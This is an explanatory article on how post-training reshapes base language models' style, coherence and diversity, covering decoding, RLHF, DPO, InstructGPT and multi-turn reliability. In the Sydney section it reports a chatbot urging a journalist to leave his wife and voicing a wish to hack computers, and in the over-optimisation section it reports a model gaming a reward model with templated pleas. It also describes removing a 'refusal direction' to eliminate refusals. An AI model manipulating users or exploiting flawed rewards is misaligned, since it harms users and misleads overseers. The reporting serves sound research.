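# How post-training changes the style and coherence of pretrained language models

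## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word throughout trillions of words of web pages, books and program code, and the training program adjusts its numerical weights to make the actual text more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the base model into an assistant or into a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

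A common claim is that base models wander off topic, switch voice and vary unpredictably from one attempt to the next. On this view, post-training gives a model a steady style and a recognisable character.

### Predicting a token, then picking one

Models work on tokens, which are mostly whole words and otherwise fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) uses the example "The study found that". A model might put 8% on "participants" as the next token, 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students", and smaller amounts on thousands of others. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This repeats until the network produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

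The picking rule affects the text a good deal. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be dull and repetitive. Drawing at random according to the probabilities avoids the repetition, but Barolo explains that it picks an odd token fairly often, because there are so many of them even though each is unlikely. The network then has to continue from that token. A rambling sample therefore reflects both the model and the picking rule, and some of the incoherence that people see in base models may come from the picking rule.

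Two settings control the randomness of sampling. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, one above 1 flattens the differences, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold a share p of the probability, such as 95%. Both settings act on probabilities the model has already computed, whereas post-training changes the weights that produce those probabilities.

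### One prompt, two models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, correctly starts with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights, and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

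Both outputs contain the right name. They differ in what sort of document the prompt seems to open. On the web, half a sentence about 2006 may well be part of a page of loosely joined facts, and the base model produces such a page. Lambert has a second example that makes the point more cleanly. After "What is the capital of France?" a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. That is useless as an answer and perfectly sensible as a continuation. (These are single samples, picked to illustrate a contrast, so they say nothing about how often a base model drifts.)

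### The stages, and who supplies the signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, and only the tokens of the answer count towards the error. Marker tokens show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins, which is how the model learns to treat a question as something to answer. SFT on instructions with answers is usually called instruction tuning. The model learns to imitate complete answers, which at first were written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their answers to about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3. Other models now write most of the examples, so a new model can pick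 up the style of an older one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT on roughly 2.3 million reasoning texts from just two "teacher" models.

Imitation gives no information about which of two acceptable answers is better. For that, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They then trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training pushes the numbers towards values where

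$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, there is a 73% chance that a labeller prefers it, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities. The preference data is noisy, since the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It also reflects any tastes they share, such as a liking for longer answers, whether or not anyone meant the model to learn them.

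In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. No human reads the answers at this stage. Unlike SFT, RLHF trains the model on its own text and scores each answer as a whole, so training can also make bad answers less probable.

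*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that skips the reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Either people or a model can choose which answer is preferred. For example, some of the pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct version came from a GPT model acting as judge. RLHF and DPO are both called preference training.

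In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program replaces the judge. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Wording, layout and even language don't affect this reward, unless the developers add a separate reward for them.

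Post-training initially used very little computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 units of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The share has since grown, and Lambert puts it at about 5% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made checkable rewards popular. The order of stages has also become less fixed. Several recent developers first train a group of specialist models, nine of them for Kimi K3, and then train one final model on its own outputs with the specialists as teachers.

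### What a reward does to the probabilities

If a model did nothing but maximise reward, the best policy would be to find the single highest-scoring answer and give it every time. RLHF normally includes a penalty against this. For a prompt x and answers y, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right),$$

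or in words: maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, typically the one that came out of SFT.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is under the new model than under the old one, averaged over the answers the new model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the new model often writes things the old one would hardly ever have written. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a high β keeps the model near its starting point even when moving further would earn more reward.

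The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z only rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To prove this, we divide the objective by −β, so that maximising it becomes minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π equals the right-hand side.

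Suppose a model gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.5 + 0.521 + 0.464 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}.$$

Three equally likely answers would give the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits, and a model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of 0. If the reward of A rises from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0, and β is 1, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108, and the entropy drops to 1.10 bits. The table shows some variations.

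| Change | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.49 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 1.23 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 1.56 |
| Reward 1 for A, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 1.10 |
| Reward 1 for A, β = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| Reward 1 for C, β = 1 | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.405 | 1.54 |

The fourth row is the optimum for its reward, as we can check by subtracting the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) from the expected reward. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, always answering A gives 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and the compromise gives 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62.

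In the last row, rewarding the rarest answer made the distribution more even, so a reward does not always lower entropy. It does when it favours what the model already tended to write, or when β is small enough for one answer to take most of the probability.

When only A becomes more likely, B and C keep their original ratio of 3 to 2 because their rewards are equal. Likewise, if a checker gives 1 to every correct solution, the correct solutions at the optimum keep the proportions they had relative to one another in the starting model, and only the wrong ones become less likely. Actual training approaches the optimum through a limited number of samples and may never reach it. If a trained model has narrowed to one kind of correct solution, this formula alone does not explain it.

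DPO comes out of the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward through the two models' probabilities, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that into the formula for preferences. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, what remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

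$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the model to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves diversity by guarding against mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving one or a few answers. Many recipes for reasoning models still drop it. Lambert explains that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, and that developers want the model to explore further during long runs. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage also has no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the solution above no longer applies, and nothing in the objective protects diversity.

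### Four properties that can move apart

"Idiosyncratic" could describe several different things about a model's text, and it helps to keep four of them separate.

Style is how something is said, including word choice, grammar, punctuation, layout, length and tone. "Paris." and "Great question! The capital of France is Paris." state the same fact in two styles. Coherence is how well the parts of one text fit together. The Llama continuation that moved from a president to plant breeders lacks it. Consistency is how well a model's outputs agree with each other, so judging it requires comparing several. A model that calls the tomato a fruit in one conversation and denies it in the next because the user phrased the question differently is inconsistent, even if each answer reads well. Diversity is how much the answers to one prompt differ from each other. If sixteen requests for a short story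 all produce stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper, diversity is low.

Consistency and diversity can conflict. A model that says 7 every time someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10 is perfectly consistent but has no diversity. Giving the same answer every time is a defect here, though it would be ideal if someone asked for the capital of France.

Karouzos and colleagues collected sixteen stories per prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and its post-trained versions. A judging model preferred the stories from the fully post-trained Think and Instruct versions to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The post-trained stories were also much more alike in meaning than the base model's, but the Think version's stories were more varied in wording. Diversity therefore needs at least two measurements, one for wording and one for meaning.

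## What models write after pretraining alone

People who call base models idiosyncratic may mean that the text becomes incoherent, that the model has no character of its own, or that it does things nobody can trace to its training data. The evidence for these claims differs considerably, and for recent models the best supported is that they have no character of their own.

### Broken text

The classic evidence for broken text comes from GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI announced in 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and generated continuations using different methods of choosing words. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and looks for the text with the highest total probability. It produced half a sentence about a study,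 then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling, which draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, produced a story about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge".

The weights were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the picking rule. To measure it, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the start of a real web page, and compared them with human text. One of their measures was perplexity:

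$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1\dots x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had 12 equally likely options. The aim is to match the human value, so lower isn't better. The repetition column gives the share of passages that end in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

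| Text | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which the previous section called top-p sampling. It cuts off what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together get too much probability. If unsuitable tokens hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has only a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of avoiding them all. The cut leaves between one and about a thousand tokens, depending on how many could plausibly come next.

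*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later explained theoretically why this works. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token picked has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could really occur at that point in the text. So the tail does contain some of the model's own error, and the picking rule determines whether that error appears in the text.

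Loops have a different cause. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Names, choruses and product listings recur in ordinary text, so a phrase that has appeared twice is much more likely to appear again than one that hasn't appeared. A good predictor therefore has to copy from earlier text, and researchers have found components in these networks, called induction heads, that do so. Roughly, an induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them, and each repetition adds another occurrence.

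Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase, and the probability of each token has reached 90%. Random sampling repeats the whole phrase with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and otherwise leaves the loop. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because it always picks the most likely token and each repetition raises the probabilities further.

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that a better model would avoid this. People rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row, perhaps because they avoid stating the obvious, so even a very good predictor's most probable text is not the most human-like.

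### A voice taken from the prompt

A base model has no default personality, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* puts it, and imitates the author of whatever text it is given. This follows from the training. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of authors, and the prediction error falls when the predictions suit the particular author of the text at hand. An ideal predictor would weigh up the possible authors a:

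$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_a P(a\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{text},a).$$

A simple calculation shows how quickly a pretrained model can settle on one author's voice, though no one claims that the network stores a list of authors and does this arithmetic. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a certain columnist having written a passage, and each distinctive phrase is four times as likely to come from her as from anyone else. After five such phrases the odds are about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024. After ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in her favour. When the prompt is only half a sentence, many authors remain possible, and two samples from it may follow different ones. The sampled words then count as evidence too, so an odd early choice can shape the rest of the text.

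Understanding AI prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with 143 words from a recent article by Timothy B. Lee, one of the publication's writers. The model named him as the author, although Meta had released it before he wrote the article. Its continuation was a poor imitation of him, which suggests that a model can recognise a writer's voice without being able to sustain it. The training data may have held too little of his writing for a better imitation.

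A user with access to the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI has not released to the public, gave a longer account of much the same behavior. The model imitated the user's voice and views fairly well, but some continuations drifted into continental philosophy unless the user kept selecting against it. It could make accurate guesses about a writer from a couple of careful paragraphs, but with shorter prompts its guesses fitted a common type of person. It reacted more strongly than earlier base models to small changes and flaws in the prompt. After some incoherent text, it would even complain about the gibberish and then output the end-of-document token. These are the impressions of one user who picked the best of four continuations at each step and published no transcripts, so they don't show how often any of this happens.

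A prompt can also make a base model write as an assistant. If we put "User:" before the question about the capital of France and "Assistant:" after it, the model will answer the question instead of writing more quiz questions. It will then write the user's next message too.

### Behaviour with no source in the data

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) provides a definition for the third claim. It sorts a model's behaviour by how it relates to the training data. Some patterns occur in both the data and the model's output, such as a summary after the letters "TL;DR". Others, such as consistency over a very long story, occur in the data but not in the output. The paper reserves "idiosyncratic" for behaviour that the training data does not appear to cause directly. Its example is that many large models, when translating a sentence, rate an empty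 translation as the best one.

The most probable text can be an empty one, in good part because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with every token. If each of the 20 tokens in a correct translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. If the model gives a 1% probability to ending immediately, the empty text is about twelve times as probable as the correct translation. Random sampling would produce the empty text about once in a hundred attempts, but a search for the most probable text would return it every time. GPT-2 behaved similarly in 2019 experiments, where beam search with 64 or more candidates tended to stop right after the prompt.

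Even the textbook case of idiosyncratic behaviour depends heavily on the rule for picking each token. Other cases are hard to establish because someone would have to show that nothing in trillions of words of training text led to the behaviour, and developers seldom publish that text.

### The Sydney episode

People often cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of base-model behaviour in a product. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of testers in February 2023, and they came to know it by its internal code name, Sydney. Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that its replies expressed anger, fear and confusion. In one, it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it wrote that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

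Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post from the following days, attributed the problem to long chats. After 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft explained that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. A manager on the Bing team added on Twitter that the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message. If two people have been arguing for ten turns, the most likely continuation is more argument. Microsoft soon capped conversations at six turns.

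This behavior resembles that of a text predictor following its context. Outside observers proposed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues without any RLHF, citing the loops, the drift in long chats and how little time Microsoft had. Press reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching without more training fit this account. Others objected that earlier models without RLHF repeated themselves far less, and that preference training towards a badly chosen character could have produced the same behavior.

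Microsoft has never published enough to decide between these accounts. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and that the company had spent months developing "a customized set of capabilities and techniques" around it, but did not say which version of GPT-4 it was or what further training it had. The product also fed web pages into the conversation, and these soon included news stories about Sydney. Even if the observers were right, Sydney was not a base model, because fine-tuning on dialogues is a form of post-training. Its temperament was also recognisable from one user to the next, which is hard to explain if the model had no settled character, unless the fine-tuning or the hidden instructions supplied one.

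### Why recent base models are not a clean control

Transcripts of Sydney and articles about it then spread across the web, where developers collect training text. In August 2024 a user showed that Llama 3.1 405B Base could write a rant about Roose in Sydney's voice. ChatGPT's answers have spread far more widely, so pretraining alone may now expose a model to a lot of chatbot prose.

Developers also add such material on purpose. Alibaba's report on its Qwen2 models says the pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models, as well as instructions with answers. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to remove unsafe content. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which scientists prize because it is free of fallout.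 They note that no one can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama's, were trained on other models' output.

Even base models refuse some harmful requests, a behavior many researchers had assumed models learn only in post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

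Kissane and colleagues also measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, which they treated as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 almost eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

Meta collected the web text for the third model, LLaMA 1, before ChatGPT came out, yet it also refused about half the requests, so leaked chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version moralised at length, and removing the direction did not stop it from refusing. The refusing itself may come from human writing, in which people often turn down harmful requests, while the familiar wording of the later models' refusals probably comes partly from chatbots.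 LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so weakness could explain part of the difference.

Comparing a recent base model with its own post-trained version still measures what that post-training added, but it probably understates how much post-training changes a model pretrained only on human text. The older models avoid this problem, but they make more mistakes of every kind.

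### What remains with a longer prompt and better sampling

GPT-2 was not fully coherent even with nucleus sampling. In one sample, a news story about stranded whales turned into a story about birds. Larger models given more context do far better. Milička and colleagues used the first 500 words of published English texts as prompts and compared each model continuation with the real one. The continuations from Llama 3.1 405B Base were about as close in style to the originals as one half of a human text is to the other.

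Most base models could not write usable Czech and instead repeated fragments or switched to English. The instruction-tuned version of Llama also failed, which suggests that the cause was too little Czech in the training data rather than a lack of post-training. At temperature 0, some models repeated a single Czech sentence or paragraph endlessly, much as GPT-2 had done in English. The claim that base models write broken text therefore holds mainly for small models, languages with little training data, and decoding methods that always pick the most likely token.

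Larger base models' output still depends on the prompt. When Kissane and colleagues used Gemma's official chat format on the base model, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, but slightly different marker words produced proper answers. In a check reported in the discussion below their post, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare "User:" and "Assistant:". When the prompt began with two sentences about a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Measurements of a base model's behavior therefore partly reflect the prompt, and samples can vary most when the prompt is short.

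When Milička and colleagues gave post-trained models the same 500 words, the models tended instead to summarise the text, rate it or answer questions in it, and continued it only when explicitly told to.

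## InstructGPT: the first large comparison before and after feedback training

Testing whether post-training makes text more coherent requires scoring coherence separately from other qualities of a good answer. OpenAI did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), part of the project that led to InstructGPT. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The paper compared base models, which saw a few good summaries in the prompt, with supervised models, which were fine-tuned on summaries by Reddit users, and feedback models, which had also gone through RLHF on about 65,000 human comparisons.

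Labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights (1.3B) to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

### Coherence was already high

Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A coherent summary was easy to understand on its own and free of English errors. An accurate summary stuck to what was in the post, and one with good coverage included the important information. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) repeats these definitions almost word for word in its instructions to an AI rater.

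Feedback training raised all four scores above those of the supervised models, and coverage improved the most. Coherence had little room to rise because every model already scored high on it. One base model summarised a long post about a scheduling mistake as "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." This summary got 7 for coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. The 6.7B feedback model's fuller summary got 6 for coherence, 6 for coverage and 5 overall.

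The task made coherence easy. The texts were too short for the loops that greedy decoding causes in longer ones, and the base models had good examples to follow. They also copied a lot from the post. Measured by pairs of adjacent words, 61% of the 6.7B base model's text overlapped with the post, compared with 46% for the feedback model. Simply repeating the post's title could earn a 7 for coherence. So the ratings show that base models can write a coherent sentence or two, but not that they can write a coherent page.

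The feedback models also wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the extra length explained about a third of the 6.7B feedback model's lead in preference rate over the supervised model.

### Garbled text from too much training

In the same project, optimizing too hard against a reward model produced some very strange prose. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier reward model to train a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

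One of these models had a KL divergence of 250 from its supervised starting point, compared with 14 for the final 6.7B model. Over a 50-token summary, a divergence of 14 means that each token the trained model writes is, on average, about 1.3 times as probable under that model as under the supervised one. At a divergence of 250, each token is about 150 times as probable.

For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the overtrained model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries followed much the same template, in which someone "stubbornly" does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

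The starting model did not write like this, so here the feedback training created the idiosyncratic style. Some tests of the reward models suggest how. The 1.3B reward model scored the first three sentences of a post higher in their original order than in a shuffled order only 68% of the time, so it was rather weak at judging coherence. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, it usually scored a human-written summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end. A bias like this could explain the pleas for help.

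### GPT-3 and its tuned versions

InstructGPT applied the method to instructions of all kinds. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test checked whether candidates noticed sensitive content, agreed with the researchers' rankings and could answer delicate requests well. About three-quarters of the 19 contractors who answered a survey were under 35, and most were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American.

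The contractors wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 SFT prompts. Customers who had tried OpenAI's models on its website supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and 8% were chats. Almost all the prompts were in English.

The comparison covered five kinds of model, each at 1.3B, 6B and 175B:

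- GPT-3, the base model.
- GPT-3 with a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the best one.
- The SFT model.
- The "PPO" model, named after the reinforcement learning algorithm, which had gone through SFT and then RLHF.
- The "PPO-ptx" model, which also trained on some pretraining text during RLHF. This is the version called InstructGPT.

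The models answered prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. GPT-3 did worst, followed by prompted GPT-3, SFT and the two RLHF versions, which were about equal. In direct comparisons at 175B, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. By the preference formula in the first section, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. A good prompt therefore closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any further training.

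Labellers even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many weights. The test prompts could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

The kind of training example mattered more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public instruction collections, FLAN and T0. These models did about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

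Factual reliability improved too. On closed tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3 invented something 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, nearly all of the improvement came from training on preferences rather than from imitating good answers. In the standard question-and-answer format, 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT, 75% after PPO and 69% after PPO-ptx.

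### Lower scores on public tests

RLHF also made the model worse at some things. These are the 175B models' scores on four public tests, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need reasoning with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
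| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The PPO-ptx model recovered most of the loss because its training kept rewarding good text prediction, through a term added to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

This is the average log-probability of passages z from GPT-3's training data, with a weight γ of 27.8. Adding it hardly changed how much labellers liked the answers. A stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute. On the 1.3B model, even 100 times the usual β left some of the performance loss, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL term only restrains the model on its own answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining passages cover many other kinds of text.

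Style may explain part of the loss. DROP and SQuADv2 score an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the answer "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is correct but scores 60 out of 100, because only three of its seven words match. SFT cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 when examples showed the expected format. It had apparently kept the ability and changed only its default way of answering.

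That can't explain everything, because the PPO model stayed well behind even with examples. SFT and PPO also both lowered scores on HellaSwag, where wording isn't a problem because the model only has to give the right option the highest probability.

### What a preference rate measures

A labeller may prefer an answer for its content, for its style or because it does what the user asked. Under the guidelines, labellers were to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Helpfulness alone included writing clearly, answering the intended question and not rambling. A single preference combines all of these criteria, and labellers did not score coherence separately.

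For example, one prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list. GPT-3 wrote the recipe's missing last step, with an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT also wrote the baking step, but then wrote the list. Much of the 85% could reflect such cases, in which GPT-3 wrote sensible text that didn't fulfill the request.

Labellers' preference for a model's answers also doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. The 1.3B InstructGPT, which was preferred to a far larger GPT-3, was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than the untuned GPT-3 of its own size. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175B InstructGPT replied that there were "many theories" and listed several in a measured, expert tone. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that no one could accurately predict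 this. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, so agreement between labellers partly reflects common instructions. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, but they came from the same suppliers. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The model had learned the shared preferences of this workforce, which are broader than the quirks of a few people but don't represent users in general.

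The closest thing to a coherence score came from a side experiment on toxicity. Labellers saw the start of a sentence, often a rude one, and rated from 1 to 7 how plausibly each 175B model had continued it. The SFT model, which had been through only the first stage of post-training, scored lowest, below the pretrained GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its answers might be very short or broken. That would fit the SFT data, in which half of the contractors' answers to their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

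### Conversations with several turns

Ratings of single answers also don't measure how models perform over a longer conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One was a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A small GPT model played the user.

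Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction and over 200,000 conversations in all. Scores were on average 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Giving all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

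They then separated ability from reliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instruction across turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, to around 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to 0 barely helped in conversation. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points there, although it fell from 18 points to 3 when the model got the whole instruction at once.

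The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 in conversation. A final message that repeated all the facts raised its score only to 77, presumably because its earlier attempts were still in the context.

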